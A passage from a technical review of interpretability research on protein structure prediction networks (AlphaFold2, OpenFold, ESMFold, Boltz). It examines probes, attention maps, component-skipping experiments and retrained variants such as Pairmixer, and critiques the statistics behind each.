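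The averaged map outperformed the Categorical Jacobian, an established method that substitutes every other amino acid at every position and records how the model's predictions change elsewhere. On 29 proteins unlike ESM-2's training sequences, the margin was 9 percentage points for the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2. The three-billion-parameter version, which ESMFold uses, showed the same pattern. Both methods scored 30 to 36 points lower on these proteins than on a standard benchmark. Thorstenson treats the drop as an upper limit on how much overlap with the training data inflated earlier results, since the new proteins may also be harder.

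Liu and colleagues' probe can't reproduce these maps because it multiplies only matching entries of the two residues' vectors, whereas an attention score uses learned weights to combine every entry of one vector with every entry of the other. The most informative heads may also be in layers earlier than the final one, which the probe uses. The gain of 0.318 is therefore relative to one way of reading ESM-2's final layer, and the model itself may lack much less information than that gain suggests.

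An older comparison suggests that the trunk would still outperform a baseline that included attention maps. Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring evolution-aware & -free protein language models as protein function predictors*, predicted contacts from the attention maps of ESM-1b, a predecessor of ESM-2, and from AlphaFold2's trunk. Among the $L$ highest-ranked pairs more than six positions apart, 54% were contacts for ESM-1b and 94.6% for AlphaFold2. Many of the test proteins were in AlphaFold2's training data, but results on 48 newer ones were broadly similar. AlphaFold2 also uses alignments, but MSA Transformer, a language model that uses them too, reached only 66%, so alignments alone probably don't explain the gap. For ESMFold, the direct test would be to add Thorstenson's averaged map to the baseline and measure the gain again.

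### Secondary structure, burial and functional sites

Secondary structure is easy to decode from residue vectors throughout the trunk. Jedryszek and colleagues trained linear probes on Boltz-1's single representation at every second block, and the F1 scores for helix, strand and coil were always between 0.79 and 0.90. The representations came from a pass they call "recycle 1". If they count from zero, this is the second pass, so the high scores in early blocks wouldn't show that secondary structure is available from the beginning of a prediction.

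The trunk's output also contained information about sequence chemistry. Probes identified amino acid type almost perfectly. They identified signal peptides, short segments that direct a protein to its destination in the cell, with an F1 of 0.76. In the last recorded block of the diffusion module, which produces Boltz-1's coordinates, the signal-peptide score had fallen to 0.35, while the scores for helix, strand and coil had changed by at most 0.02. The pair vectors also contain chemical information, since Lu and colleagues could decode residue charge from them in early blocks.

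Hu and colleagues measured how much of this secondary structure comes from the alignment. They added a linear layer to each network and retrained all the weights to assign residues to eight classes, so their scores reflect what the networks can learn as well as what they already represent. AlphaFold2's trunk was 78.5% accurate with alignments and 71.6% without them, while ESM-1b was 70.3% accurate from single sequences. The small difference between ESM-1b and the trunk without alignments fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the trunk code adds only 0.008 for strand.

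Liu and colleagues also tracked how easily burial and catalytic residues could be detected in ESM-2's last layer and then across ESMFold's blocks. Catalytic residues were easiest to detect in ESM-2 and became harder to detect with depth. Burial became easier to detect, and they conclude that the trunk computes it. But the trunk code added nothing to ESM-2's burial score, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

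The two results are compatible if the curve measures the best single feature at each depth, as several of their other detection scores do. The trunk could gather information about burial that ESM-2 spreads over many entries into one feature. The curve would then rise even though a probe that already combines all of ESM-2's entries would not improve.

Their burial detector reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.827 for the full probe, but the two were scored differently. The detector's score compares only residues of the same type within the same protein. The probe's score depends on comparisons across proteins, where a feature's typical level may differ. Comparing the two scores therefore doesn't show whether the trunk adds information about burial.

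The pair representation may also encode burial in a form that this test missed. A buried residue has many others close to it, so counting the short distances in row 2 of the distance map would give a good estimate of how buried W2 is. If the burial probe received only the code of the single representation, it could not use that row. A probe on the average of the pair vectors $z_{2,1}, z_{2,2}, \dots$ would test whether the trunk as a whole represents burial better than ESM-2 does.

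High scores for functional sites need to be checked against residue type, because some amino acids are much more common at these sites than others. Liu and colleagues report that residue type alone gives an AUROC of 0.896 for active sites, 0.894 for metal binding and 0.673 for ligand binding. When they compared only residues of the same type, a feature from the trunk still detected catalytic sites with an AUROC of 0.87. Scoring residues by their distance from the protein's centre gave 0.82 without that restriction.

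In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the single and pair representations of Boltz-2, Boltz-1's successor. They counted how many annotations from the protein database UniProt a single feature could predict with an F1 of at least 0.5. The share was 29.1% for features from the middle of the trunk, 24.0% for features from block 64, and 0.8% for individual entries of ESM-2's vectors. This comparison favours Boltz-2, since its dictionary had 16,384 features and the ESM-2 vectors have 1,280 entries. It shows that single dictionary features match annotations more closely than single ESM-2 entries do. This is compatible with the small gains on functional sites, because Liu and colleagues' probe could combine all the entries and predicted those sites well from ESM-2 alone.

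### AlphaFold2 representations against language-model embeddings

If a trunk mainly adds relations between residues, its residue vectors should offer little advantage on tasks that don't depend on those relations. Chauhan (2026), in *When Does Structure Help?*, compared frozen AlphaFold2 representations with ESM-2 on three kinds of task, using linear probes and holding out whole proteins:

- Binding affinity is how strongly a protein binds a small molecule. The probe received only the protein's average vector and nothing about the molecule.
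- Flexibility is how far each residue moves in a molecular dynamics simulation. One probe predicted the amount and another whether it was above the protein's median.
- Allosteric sites are places where binding affects a distant part of the protein.

| Task | Score | ESM-2 | AlphaFold2 single | AlphaFold2 pair diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding affinity | correlation | 0.449 | 0.307 | 0.278 |
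| Flexibility, amount | correlation | 0.407 | 0.401 | 0.436 |
| Flexibility, above median | AUROC | 0.824 | 0.762 | 0.764 |
| Allosteric sites | AUROC | 0.485 | 0.548 | 0.497 |

ESM-2 was clearly better on affinity and on the second flexibility task. Chauhan takes the allostery result as evidence that AlphaFold2 preserves long-range geometric information, but calls the result directional because the dataset has only 47 proteins. The AUROC of 0.548 is also close to chance, so it supports that interpretation only weakly.

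The comparison leaves out most of what AlphaFold2 computes. From the pair representation, the probes received only the diagonal vectors $z_{ii}$, which pair each residue with itself. They never received a vector for two different residues, such as $z_{2,11}$, so the results are weak evidence about the rest of the pair representation. Chauhan also ran AlphaFold2 without alignments so that both networks had the same input, which probably made AlphaFold2's structures worse.

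The study's most useful result concerns leakage between residues of the same protein. When Chauhan split the flexibility data by residue instead of by protein, the correlation was 0.672 for ESM-2 and about 0.600 for the pair diagonal. Holding out whole proteins reduced it by 39% to 0.407 for ESM-2 and by 27% to 0.436 for the pair diagonal, which then scored higher than ESM-2. Residues in a flexible protein tend to be flexible, so a probe that recognises a protein from its training residues can predict the flexibility of its other residues without learning what makes a residue flexible. Any probe of residue properties, including burial and secondary structure, can have this problem.

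In *A multimodal human protein embeddings database*, Sajol, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) also ran AlphaFold2 without alignments and averaged its single representation over each protein. Their best network for predicting which human proteins interact had an AUROC of 0.845 with these vectors, 0.843 with vectors from the language model ESM-2, and 0.874 with vectors from ProtTrans, another language model. They split the data by interaction, so the same protein could appear in both training and test pairs, and all three scores may overstate performance on new proteins.

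Even with alignments, AlphaFold2's trunk was less accurate than ESM-1b (79.4% against 84.0%) when Hu and colleagues used them to predict whether a protein binds metal ions. Liu and colleagues compared ESMFold's trunk with ESM-2 at retrieving proteins with the same enzyme class or fold, and found that which did better depended on how the residue codes were pooled. They point out that pooling also discards the relations between residues, where they had found the trunk's largest gains.

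### The orientation of residue frames

The relation between two residues includes more than distance. AlphaFold2's structure module gives each residue a position and a rotation, which *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls an orientation frame. If $t_i$ is the position of residue $i$'s alpha carbon and $R_i$ is its rotation matrix, the relation between $i$ and $j$ is

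$$r_{ij} = R_i^\top (t_j - t_i), \qquad R_{ij} = R_i^\top R_j$$

The vector $r_{ij}$ gives the position of $j$ in coordinates centred on $i$ and aligned with its backbone. The matrix $R_{ij}$ gives the rotation from one backbone to the other. Neither changes when the whole protein moves or turns. Together they contain six independent numbers, three each. The distance is the length of $r_{ij}$ and accounts for only one of the six.

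No published study appears to have trained a probe to decode the other five numbers, or any angles between residues, from a folding trunk's activations. Khire and colleagues decode only distances, and the strand-orientation test covers one yes-or-no property of the relation between residues in neighbouring strands.

The nearest precedent is the original AlphaFold2 work, in which Jumper and colleagues trained structure modules as probes at each Evoformer block, as described in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026). These probes output complete frames, so they show that orientations can be recovered from intermediate representations. But a structure module combines information from all residues over several rounds of attention, so it could compute the orientations from distances and residue vectors even if no single pair vector contained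 them.

A linear probe for $r_{ij}$ would be a simple extension of existing distance probes and could help show when the network determines handedness. AlphaFold2 builds each frame from three backbone atoms and obtains the third axis from a cross product of the first two. In a mirror image, the first two coordinates of $r_{ij}$ therefore stay the same and the third changes sign, while every distance is unchanged. If a probe predicted that sign well at block 10, handedness would already be decodable there. The test would have to exclude pairs within one helix, because almost all helices in proteins are right-handed and a probe could predict the sign just by detecting a helix.

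## What attention maps show

Researchers can read attention weights directly from the network, so the results do not depend on how a probe was trained. So far, they have mostly visualized these weights. The most informative measurement is of the bias that pair vectors add to attention between residues. In the middle and late blocks of ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, this bias alone separates residue pairs that are in contact from other pairs.

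### What one weight means

Folding trunks contain several kinds of attention, and a weight means something different in each:

| Attention | Networks | A weight is the share that |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment rows | AlphaFold2, OpenFold | residue $i$ takes from residue $j$, within one aligned sequence |
| Alignment columns | AlphaFold2, OpenFold | sequence $s$ takes from sequence $t$, at one residue position |
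| Between residues, with pair bias | ESMFold, Boltz-1 | residue $i$ takes from residue $j$ |
| Triangle, starting node | all four | pair $(i,j)$ takes from pair $(i,k)$ |
| Triangle, ending node | all four | pair $(i,j)$ takes from pair $(k,j)$ |

Every head in every block has its own weights. In AlphaFold2, row attention has eight heads per block and each of the two triangle attentions has four. Over 48 blocks, that makes 384 row heads and 384 triangle heads.

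The weights of one triangle head form a cube with a residue index along each axis. A heat map has only two axes, so it shows either a slice with one residue fixed or an average over that residue. In the slice that fixes W2 of the hairpin as the starting node, the entry for W11 and T10 is the attention weight on $z_{2,10}$ in the update of $z_{2,11}$. In the slice for S1, the same entry is the weight on $z_{1,10}$ in the update of $z_{1,11}$, and it may be quite different.

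A protein of 100 residues has 100 such slices per head. Averaging them gives a single picture but can hide a pattern that appears in only a few slices. If an entry is 0.9 in two slices and 0.01 in the other 98, its average is below 0.03.

### Pictures from AlphaFold2

The supplement to the AlphaFold2 paper includes a short section of attention maps. Jumper and colleagues chose short proteins with shallow alignments because their maps are easier to display, and they present only a small subset of the patterns. Their maps of the pair representation come from triangle attention around the starting node. The supplement calls this operation "row-wise pair attention", where the rows are those of the pair table. The web tutorial *Inside AlphaFold2* discusses the same patterns under alignment-row attention, probably because of that name.

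One head in the first block draws mainly on pairs of residues within about four positions of each other in the chain. Jumper and colleagues point out that hydrogen bonds in an alpha helix link residues exactly four positions apart. The tutorial makes the stronger claim that the network "learns to detect" these bonds. The pattern shows that the head uses a range suited to helices, but it looks much the same all along the chain, so it can't distinguish residues in a helix from other residues.

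The other example involves cysteines, amino acids whose side chains can form a covalent link called a disulfide bond. In slices that start at a cysteine, one early head attends mostly to pairs that lead to other cysteines, while slices that start elsewhere show little structure. Jumper and colleagues saw this in several proteins and suggest that some heads may detect possible disulfide bonds. But a head that matched amino acid types would produce the same pattern. Testing proteins that have both bonded and unbonded cysteines would distinguish the two explanations.

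The supplement also covers column attention. According to the tutorial, this attention is increasingly concentrated on the input protein's own row over successive recycling passes. In these maps, a large weight on that row means that information flows from it to the other sequences, not the reverse.

*Explaining how mutations affect AlphaFold predictions* introduces CAAT, an algorithm that uses AlphaFold's attention to select amino acid positions. Changing those positions affected predictions more than changing positions CAAT had not selected. This connects attention to the network's output, which is better evidence than an attention map alone. However, the experiment alters the input sequence, not the attention weights. It shows that attention can help locate influential positions, but those positions may affect the predicted structure through some route other than attention.

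*XCL1 Example*, from the tool's documentation, compares the human protein XCL1 with a reconstructed ancestor that has a different fold. The pipeline averages attention over all heads and blocks, subtracts one protein's map from the other's, and multiplies the result by negated BLOSUM62 scores. BLOSUM62 is a table of how readily one amino acid replaces another in evolution, so this step gives more weight to unusual substitutions. Such substitutions might change a prediction more wherever they occur, so comparing the results with a ranking of positions by BLOSUM62 alone would show how much the attention contributes.

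### VizFold

VizFold, a Georgia Tech project whose team includes Hayes and Krishnan, develops software for making attention maps. Its *attention-viz-demo* runs OpenFold, keeps the largest attention weights from each head and block, and draws them as arcs over the sequence or lines on the predicted structure. It covers row attention and triangle attention around the starting node. For triangle attention, the user chooses one residue. The example shows the last block's triangle attention for residue 18 of the protein 6KWC.

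With residue 18 fixed as the starting node, each weight still involves two more residues, although the demo describes this view as attention "from a single residue to others". An arc between residues 40 and 60 would mean that the pair (18, 40) attends to the pair (18, 60). The protein has 191 residues, so the slice for one starting node contains 36,481 weights, and 50 arcs would show about 0.1% of them.

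*A Composable and Modular Framework for Protein Structure Prediction on HPC* (Vennamreddy, Virani and colleagues, 2026) extended the software to ESMFold and Boltz-2. The ESMFold version records attention in ESM-2's 36 layers and in the structure module, but not in the 48 trunk blocks between them. Its output files mislabel ESM-2's attention as alignment-row attention.

For Boltz-2, the software captures the triangle-attention weights if it can. Otherwise, it substitutes the length of the operation's output vector for each pair, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The published demonstration used this substitute and copied the single map into four head slots. The output length indicates how strongly triangle attention acts on a pair, but not which other pairs it draws on. Vennamreddy and colleagues observe that the maps become concentrated on fewer pairs in deeper blocks and call this "consistent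 with iterative geometric refinement". Because the maps show only output sizes from a demonstration without an alignment, they provide little evidence about geometry.

They report only two statistics on attention weights, entropy (how evenly a head spreads its weights) and sparsity, computed for each ESM-2 layer on a sequence of 17 residues. Neither measures whether the large weights fall on contacts. Recording the maps added about 5% to Boltz-2's running time, and they leave benchmarking to future work. Their quantitative results on OpenFold come from probes and from bypassing components.

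### Comparing attention with contacts

Researchers first compared attention with contacts in protein language models. In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) examined five models trained on sequences alone. They counted how many of the attention weights above 0.3, across 5,000 proteins, linked residues in contact. They included only contacts between residues at least six positions apart, so that neighbours in the chain couldn't inflate the score. In each model's best head, between 44.5% and 63.2% of these large weights fell on contacts, while only 1.3% of all residue pairs were in contact.

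Vig and colleagues tested whether each head exceeded the background rate, correcting for the number of heads. They also compared the results with those from a model whose attention weights they had shuffled. They describe the analysis as "purely associative", meaning it doesn't show whether the models use these weights to make their predictions.

Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison in folding trunks, but they used the pair-to-sequence bias $b(z_{ij})$ instead of the finished attention weights. For each block, they collected the bias values for all residue pairs and computed the AUROC for separating contacts (under 8 Å) from non-contacts. The AUROC approached 1.0 in late blocks of ESMFold and reached about 0.9 over a similar range of blocks in OpenFold and Boltz-1. In example proteins, the positive values of the head-averaged bias were concentrated on contacts, including those between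 residues far apart in the chain.

This is more informative about the network than a successful probe, because the linear map that produces the bias is part of the network. The contact information in the pair vectors therefore also reaches the attention between residues.

The bias is only one part of the attention score. Suppose that without the bias, W2 would attend equally to all twelve residues of the hairpin. A bias of 3 for W11 and 0 for the rest would raise W11's weight from 8% to 65%. But if the query–key term for W11 were 3 lower than for the others, the two differences would cancel and its weight would stay at 8%. Comparing the final attention weights with contacts would show whether such cancellation is common.

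The AUROC also needs baselines. Lu and colleagues used all residue pairs, so chain separation could account for part of the score, as in the contact probes. In a protein of 100 residues with 400 contacts, a score that ranked the 197 pairs one or two positions apart first and the rest at random would have an AUROC of about 0.75. But chain separation doesn't readily explain why ESMFold's bias separates contacts better in later blocks, since information about chain separation is available from the start. Another useful baseline would replace the learned map with random ones, because contacts may differ so much from other pairs in late blocks that many linear maps would separate them.

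Even with an AUROC of 0.9, many of the highest-scoring pairs can be non-contacts. If the bias values of the 400 contacts and the 4,550 other pairs followed two normal distributions with equal spread, only about 53% of the 400 highest-scoring pairs would be contacts. ESMFold's AUROC is near 1.0, which allows far fewer such errors.

Lu and colleagues plotted each head's bias in ESMFold's block 32 for two proteins rich in beta strands. Some heads' biases closely matched the contacts, while others were diffuse or seemed to reflect other spatial relationships. They say the heads may be specialised, but that testing this would require intervention. They caution that the readouts don't measure how much the contact information contributes to the final structure. In their patching experiments, switching off the pair-to-sequence pathway for 15 blocks at a time had little effect on whether a hairpin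 formed.

### Large weights and small effects

A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the effect of a weight depends on the vector it multiplies. Suppose a pair gives 90% of its attention to a value vector of length 0.1 and 10% to one of length 5. The first contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the second contributes a vector of length 0.5. The output gate can shrink the sum to almost nothing without changing the attention map. Later blocks may also make little use of the result. Hayes and Krishnan found that bypassing triangle attention barely changed most predictions, so even a clear triangle-attention pattern may have little effect on the final structure.

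HeadVis, a tool for language models described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, partly addresses this problem by combining attention patterns with two kinds of attribution. One identifies the features that made a query match a key, and the other what the head passed on as a result. No one appears to have published a similar analysis of a folding trunk.

Selecting heads after looking at their maps can also mislead. If each of AlphaFold2's 384 triangle heads had an independent 1% chance of resembling some known structural feature in a given protein, the chance that at least one would do so is 98%. Choosing among slices as well as heads makes a coincidence more likely. Thorstenson guarded against this in ESM-2 by choosing heads on ten proteins and testing them on others. For triangle attention, a suitable null could replace each third residue with another at the same separation along the chain.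 A head that simply gives more weight to nearby residues would then score no better than the null.

A head can also match more than one label. Vig and colleagues found a head in one language model that directed 49% of its large weights to binding sites and 64% to sites of chemical modification, even though modification sites make up only 0.8% of positions. Checking only binding sites would have left the description of this head incomplete.

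The multiplicative update has no attention map, because it assigns no weights to the third residues. Its input gates can't replace one, since each gate depends on only one pair. The closest equivalent would be the length of each product $a_{ik} \odot b_{jk}$. For W2 and W11, that gives twelve lengths, one for each possible third residue. These lengths could be misleading, since long products with opposite signs can cancel.

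Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues' masking experiment suggests that a small share of the products accounts for most of the update's effect, but it doesn't show where the third residues in those products lie in the structure. If the update works like a soft minimum over detours, the largest products for W2 and W11 should come from residues on short paths between them. Researchers could test this by comparing the product lengths with the detour lengths in the final structure, using third residues at matched chain separations as a control.

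## Removing triangle operations from trained and retrained networks

Researchers also remove operations and measure the effect, because an attention map can't show whether a prediction needs the operation that produced the map. They can skip an operation in a trained network to test whether that network depends on it, or train a new network without the operation to test whether it can do as well.

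Removing an operation from a trained network can give a different result from retraining the network without it. A trained network may depend on an operation only because its other weights developed alongside it, while a new network would learn to work without it. An operation may also speed up learning but contribute little once training is over, so removing it then barely reduces accuracy.

### Skipping a component in every block

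Hayes and Krishnan tested how much OpenFold depends on its components by bypassing each one. From 185 recent CAMEO proteins of fewer than 700 residues, none of which were in its training data, they kept the 154 that the intact network predicted with a TM-score above 0.7. They ran every prediction three times with each component bypassed and averaged the scores. They ran OpenFold without recycling, which made little difference on these proteins (0.7%).

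| Skipped in all 48 blocks | Loss of TM-score |
|---|---|
| Triangle attention | minimal for most proteins |
| Row attention | minor for most proteins |
| Row attention and triangle attention | median 0.089 |
| Multiplicative updates | varies widely between proteins |
| Multiplicative updates and triangle attention | large |
| Column attention | large for most proteins |
| Pair transition | median 0.765 |
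| MSA transition | median 0.829 |

The run without row and triangle attention keeps column attention, the multiplicative updates, the outer product mean and both transitions. Hayes and Krishnan nevertheless describe it as using "only" column attention, and they take its small loss as a sign that OpenFold relies heavily on evolutionary relationships.

The run is better evidence for the multiplicative updates. Skipping row attention cuts the pair-to-sequence pathway, and with triangle attention gone too, the multiplicative updates are the only way left in the trunk for one pair's vector to affect another's. Column attention works on one position at a time, so different positions in the alignment can't exchange information either. If the trunk combines information about W2, W11 and K12 in the hairpin, it has to do so in the multiplicative updates. Even so, half of the proteins lost no more than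 0.089.

Skipping both triangle operations leaves open the indirect route between pairs, which runs through row attention and the outer product mean. Accuracy is still poor, so trained OpenFold can't use that route as a substitute for the triangle operations. For most of these proteins, however, the multiplicative updates can largely make up for the loss of the other connections between pairs.

It is unclear why the multiplicative updates matter much more for some proteins than for others. Protein length doesn't explain it (the rank correlation with the loss is 0.08). For triangle attention, the loss was slightly larger in shorter proteins, with a correlation of −0.19 and a p-value of 0.018. Hayes and Krishnan conclude that shorter proteins are more sensitive to triangle attention, but a straight-line fit on length explains only 2% of the variation in the loss. They also tested nine correlations,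 so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.006.

The selection of proteins also limits the result. The cutoff of 0.7 excluded proteins that OpenFold predicts poorly, and triangle attention might matter more for those.

### Why the transitions cause the largest losses

Skipping the MSA transition lowers the TM-score by at least 0.829 for at least half of the proteins. A TM-score can't exceed 1, so these proteins end up with at most 0.171, about what two unrelated structures score. Skipping the pair transition is almost as damaging.

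Each transition processes one vector at a time, so neither moves information between residues or between pairs. The pair transition can't compare $z_{2,11}$ with $z_{2,12}$ and $z_{11,12}$, so it can't detect by itself that three distances contradict one another. The size of the loss from removing a component therefore doesn't reliably indicate that component's geometric role.

Some of the damage may come from losing a constant offset that carries no information about the protein. Suppose the pair transition adds 0.5 to one entry of every pair vector in each of 48 blocks, whatever the protein. That entry has grown by 24 by the end of the trunk, and later operations have been trained on inputs that include this offset. Skipping the transition removes the offset, which changes how the layer normalisations rescale all the other entries.

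A common way to avoid this problem is to replace a component's output with its average over many proteins, which removes only the part that varies between proteins. Hayes and Krishnan ran a similar control on the final representations, replacing them with random noise of the same mean and spread in each channel. As with zeros, losing the final pair representation caused a large drop, while losing the final alignment representation had little effect. They didn't run this control on individual components, so the losses in the table combine the effects of missing information and disrupted inputs.

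### Skipping from either end of the trunk

Khire and colleagues tested at what depth OpenFold depends on each of three components: the pair transition, the MSA transition, and the triangle operations, whose attention and multiplicative updates they bypassed together. They bypassed each component cumulatively in two series. The forward series bypasses it in block 0, then in blocks 0 and 1, and so on up to all 48 blocks. The reverse series starts with block 47 and adds earlier blocks until it reaches block 0.

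They used the same 552 proteins as for their distance probes and scored each predicted structure against the experimental one. The design required 288 predictions per protein, or about 159,000 in total, so they ran each only once.

They describe three drops in accuracy:

- In the forward series for the pair transition, the TM-score fell by about 0.7 as the skipped stretch grew to include blocks 10 to 20.
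- In the forward series for the triangle operations, it fell suddenly at around block 30.
- In the reverse series for the MSA transition, it fell sharply when the skipped stretch reached the middle blocks.

Khire and colleagues relate these drops to the two rises and two falls in triangle violations. They hypothesize that the trunk alternates between matching and correcting ("match and correct"). During matching, components on the alignment side bring in evolutionary information, and the decoded distances become less consistent. During correction, components on the pair side reconcile the distances, and violations fall. Khire and colleagues link the first correction to the pair transition and the second to the triangle operations.

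### Testing "match and correct"

The sudden drop near block 30 has at least two possible explanations. The triangle operations around that depth may be essential, as the hypothesis requires, or the network may need a certain number of blocks with working triangle operations, wherever they are. Only 17 such blocks remain when the forward series has skipped blocks 0 to 30.

The reverse series could distinguish these explanations:

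| Explanation | Forward series drops near | Reverse series drops near |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks around 30 do essential work | block 30 | block 30 |
| The network needs about 17 working blocks | block 30 | block 17 |

Khire and colleagues plot the reverse series for the triangle operations but draw no conclusion from it. Another solution would be to skip a window of, say, six consecutive blocks and move that window through the trunk. The number of skipped blocks would stay constant, so differences in the score would reflect the window's position.

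*Protenix-Mini* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that blocks can be redundant. It reports that some blocks in Protenix, an open reproduction of AlphaFold3, contribute nothing to the final structure. If OpenFold's trunk has similar redundancy, skipping blocks cumulatively can cause no visible damage for many blocks, and accuracy can then drop once the redundancy is used up. The position of the drop would be weak evidence of what the last skipped block does.

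Skipping also creates unfamiliar inputs, and the mismatch grows with the length of the skipped stretch. By block 31, the pair vectors lack 31 rounds of triangle updates, so part of the drop may come from accumulated disruption.

The match in timing between the drops and the violation curve is also weaker evidence than it seems. Taking the middle of each reported range, violations peak at about blocks 8 and 32, with a trough at 21. They fall over 28 of the 47 steps between blocks, so a drop at a random depth would have a 60% chance of coinciding with falling violations and a 40% chance with rising ones. Two pair-side drops and one alignment-side drop would then all fit the hypothesis by chance about one time in seven. The fit is also inexact, because block 30 lies at the start of the range for the second peak, before violations begin to fall.

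The first correction has a more basic problem because it relies on the pair transition, which processes each pair separately. The transition could turn information already in $z_{2,11}$ into a form that a distance probe reads more accurately, which might reduce violations. But reconciling that pair's distance with others requires an operation that brings in other pairs. The triangle operations could do this in the same blocks, with the transition processing their output. However, the sudden drop near block 30 suggests that the network can lose its earlier triangle operations without much harm to the final structure.

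The hypothesis remains possible, but the skipping experiments mostly show that OpenFold's tolerance for missing components depends on which components are skipped and where the skipping starts.

### Retraining without triangle attention

The AlphaFold2 paper includes a retrained network labeled "no triangles, biasing, or gating", which was less accurate than the full network. It lacked the triangle operations, the biases that let pair vectors influence attention, and the gates that scale each operation's output. It still had ordinary attention along the rows and columns of the pair table, so pairs could exchange information without the third edge of the triangle. This comparison doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy came from removing the triangle operations. Hayes and Krishnan cite it as an example of the coarse changes that earlier studies tested.

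Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues separated the operations more cleanly with Pairmixer, their version of Boltz-1 without triangle attention. They trained it from scratch alongside Boltz-1's usual trunk, the Pairformer, with the same data and the same number of training steps and blocks. They also trained a Transformer whose trunk updates only the single representation. The pair vectors from the alignment module stay fixed in this trunk but still bias its attention.

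The table below shows results for the largest models at the end of training, tested on several hundred structures. Scores use the best of five predictions for each structure. The third column is the share of interfaces between proteins that are at least acceptable (a DockQ score above 0.23), and the fourth is the share of small molecules placed within 2 Å.

| Trunk | lDDT | Interfaces | Small molecules | GPU-days of training |
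|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairformer | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 421 |
| Pairmixer | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 269 |
| Transformer | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 232 |

Pairmixer matched the Pairformer with about a third less computing time. It also lacks the updates to the single representation, so the comparison, if anything, favours the Pairformer. The two networks' lDDT scores were within 5 points on 89% of the structures, and neither had a clear advantage on long proteins or on those with few relatives in the alignment. With 24 blocks instead of 48, Pairmixer scored 0.76 and the Pairformer 0.75, and with 12 blocks they scored 0.73 and 0.74.

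One result favours the Pairformer. On targets from CASP15, the 2022 round of the blind test, 64% of its interfaces were acceptable, compared with 52% for Pairmixer. It also led on this measure at every other model size and training stage. But the test includes only 14 complexes, so the final gap is fewer than two complexes, and all the comparisons use the same 14. On 70 complexes of antibodies with their targets, the Pairformer and Pairmixer each got 23% right and the Transformer got 8%.

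An earlier stage of training gives a different picture. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues removed one component at a time from a 12-block Pairformer and trained each version for a shorter period, on 3 million samples instead of 6.8 million:

| Removed from the Pairformer | lDDT | Interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Updates to the single representation | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Triangle attention | 0.70 | 0.55 |
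| Multiplicative updates | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Triangle attention clearly helped here. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues say that Pairmixer recovers with more training, and the 12-block version reached 0.73 on the full schedule. Triangle attention may therefore help a small network learn from fewer examples without raising its final accuracy.

Removing the multiplicative updates lowered lDDT as much as removing triangle attention did, and lowered interface scores slightly more. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues didn't train that version on the full schedule, so it might have recovered too. Their title, *Triangle Multiplication is All You Need*, is justified if it means that a trunk with multiplication doesn't also need triangle attention, but they haven't shown that a trunk needs multiplication. They note that MiniFold, another simplified predictor, also builds its trunk on triangle multiplication, but that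 doesn't test whether multiplication is necessary either.

### What the Transformer lacks

The Transformer's lower score shows that updating the pair vectors in the trunk improves performance substantially in this setting. The Transformer lacks the pair transition as well as both triangle operations, so this comparison can't identify which part of the update is responsible.

The largest Transformer took 173 GPU-days in the first phase of training and Pairmixer took 192, but Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues estimate that Pairmixer performed nearly 18 times as many arithmetic operations. For the small and medium models, they trained the Transformer for as long as the Pairformer, and it still scored below Pairmixer. They didn't train the much larger Transformer that would be needed to match Pairmixer's arithmetic.

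The Transformer's distance predictions were less affected than its structures. The distogram head chose the right distance bin for 74% of pairs in the Pairformer, 73% in Pairmixer and 72% in the Transformer. Pairs beyond the head's range probably inflate these figures, because they all belong in the last bin and are easy to get right. The precision of predicted long-range contacts, which mostly avoids this problem, was 73%, 73% and 70%. These gaps look small next to the 0.08 difference in lDDT. The diffusion module may need information from the pair vectors that these measures don't capture, such as finer distances or the orientation of residues. The Transformer's predicted distances may also be less consistent with each other, and scoring each pair separately wouldn't show this.

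Recycling also raised the Transformer's lDDT more, from 0.62 with no recycles to 0.70 with ten, while the Pairformer's rose from 0.75 to 0.78. This is possibly because every pass runs the alignment module again. According to the baseline's description, that module keeps its usual operations, including triangle operations in its four blocks. If so, the Transformer network still uses triangle operations, and ten recycles (eleven passes) apply 44 blocks of them.

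### Replacing multiplication as well

A trunk could let pairs exchange information without closing any triangles. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues tried this by replacing the multiplicative updates in a 12-block Pairmixer with simpler operations:

| How pairs exchange information | lDDT | Interfaces of medium quality or better |
|---|---|---|
| Both multiplicative updates | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Incoming update only | 0.70 | 0.35 |
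| Averages over rows and columns | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Fourier transform over rows and columns | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Averaging does surprisingly well. It adds the mean of a row or column to every vector in it, so it never matches the two legs of a detour from residue $i$ to residue $j$ through a third residue. Suppose $i$ is 4 Å from one intermediary and 20 Å from another. In one protein, $j$ is 5 Å from the first and 20 Å from the second, and in another protein those two distances are swapped. The averages for $i$ and $j$ are 12 and 12.5 Å in both proteins, but the shortest detour is 9 Å in the first and 24 Å in the second. A single averaging step gives the same result in both cases, whereas a multiplicative update with suitable weights can distinguish them.

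Averaging nevertheless lowered lDDT by only 0.02. That is close to the noise between training runs, judging by Pairmixer, which scored 0.01 higher with 24 blocks than with 48 after the first phase of training. The loss on interfaces was larger, at 7 percentage points. If the alignment module kept its multiplicative updates in this experiment, some triangle operations also remained.

A larger test comes from Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues (2026), in *Triangles Are All You Need*. They introduced TriHyena, an operation that needs much less computation than the triangle operations for long chains. Its starting-node version is

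$$y_{ij} = g_{ij} \odot \sum_k h_{j-k} \odot \left(x_{ik} \odot v_{ki}\right)$$

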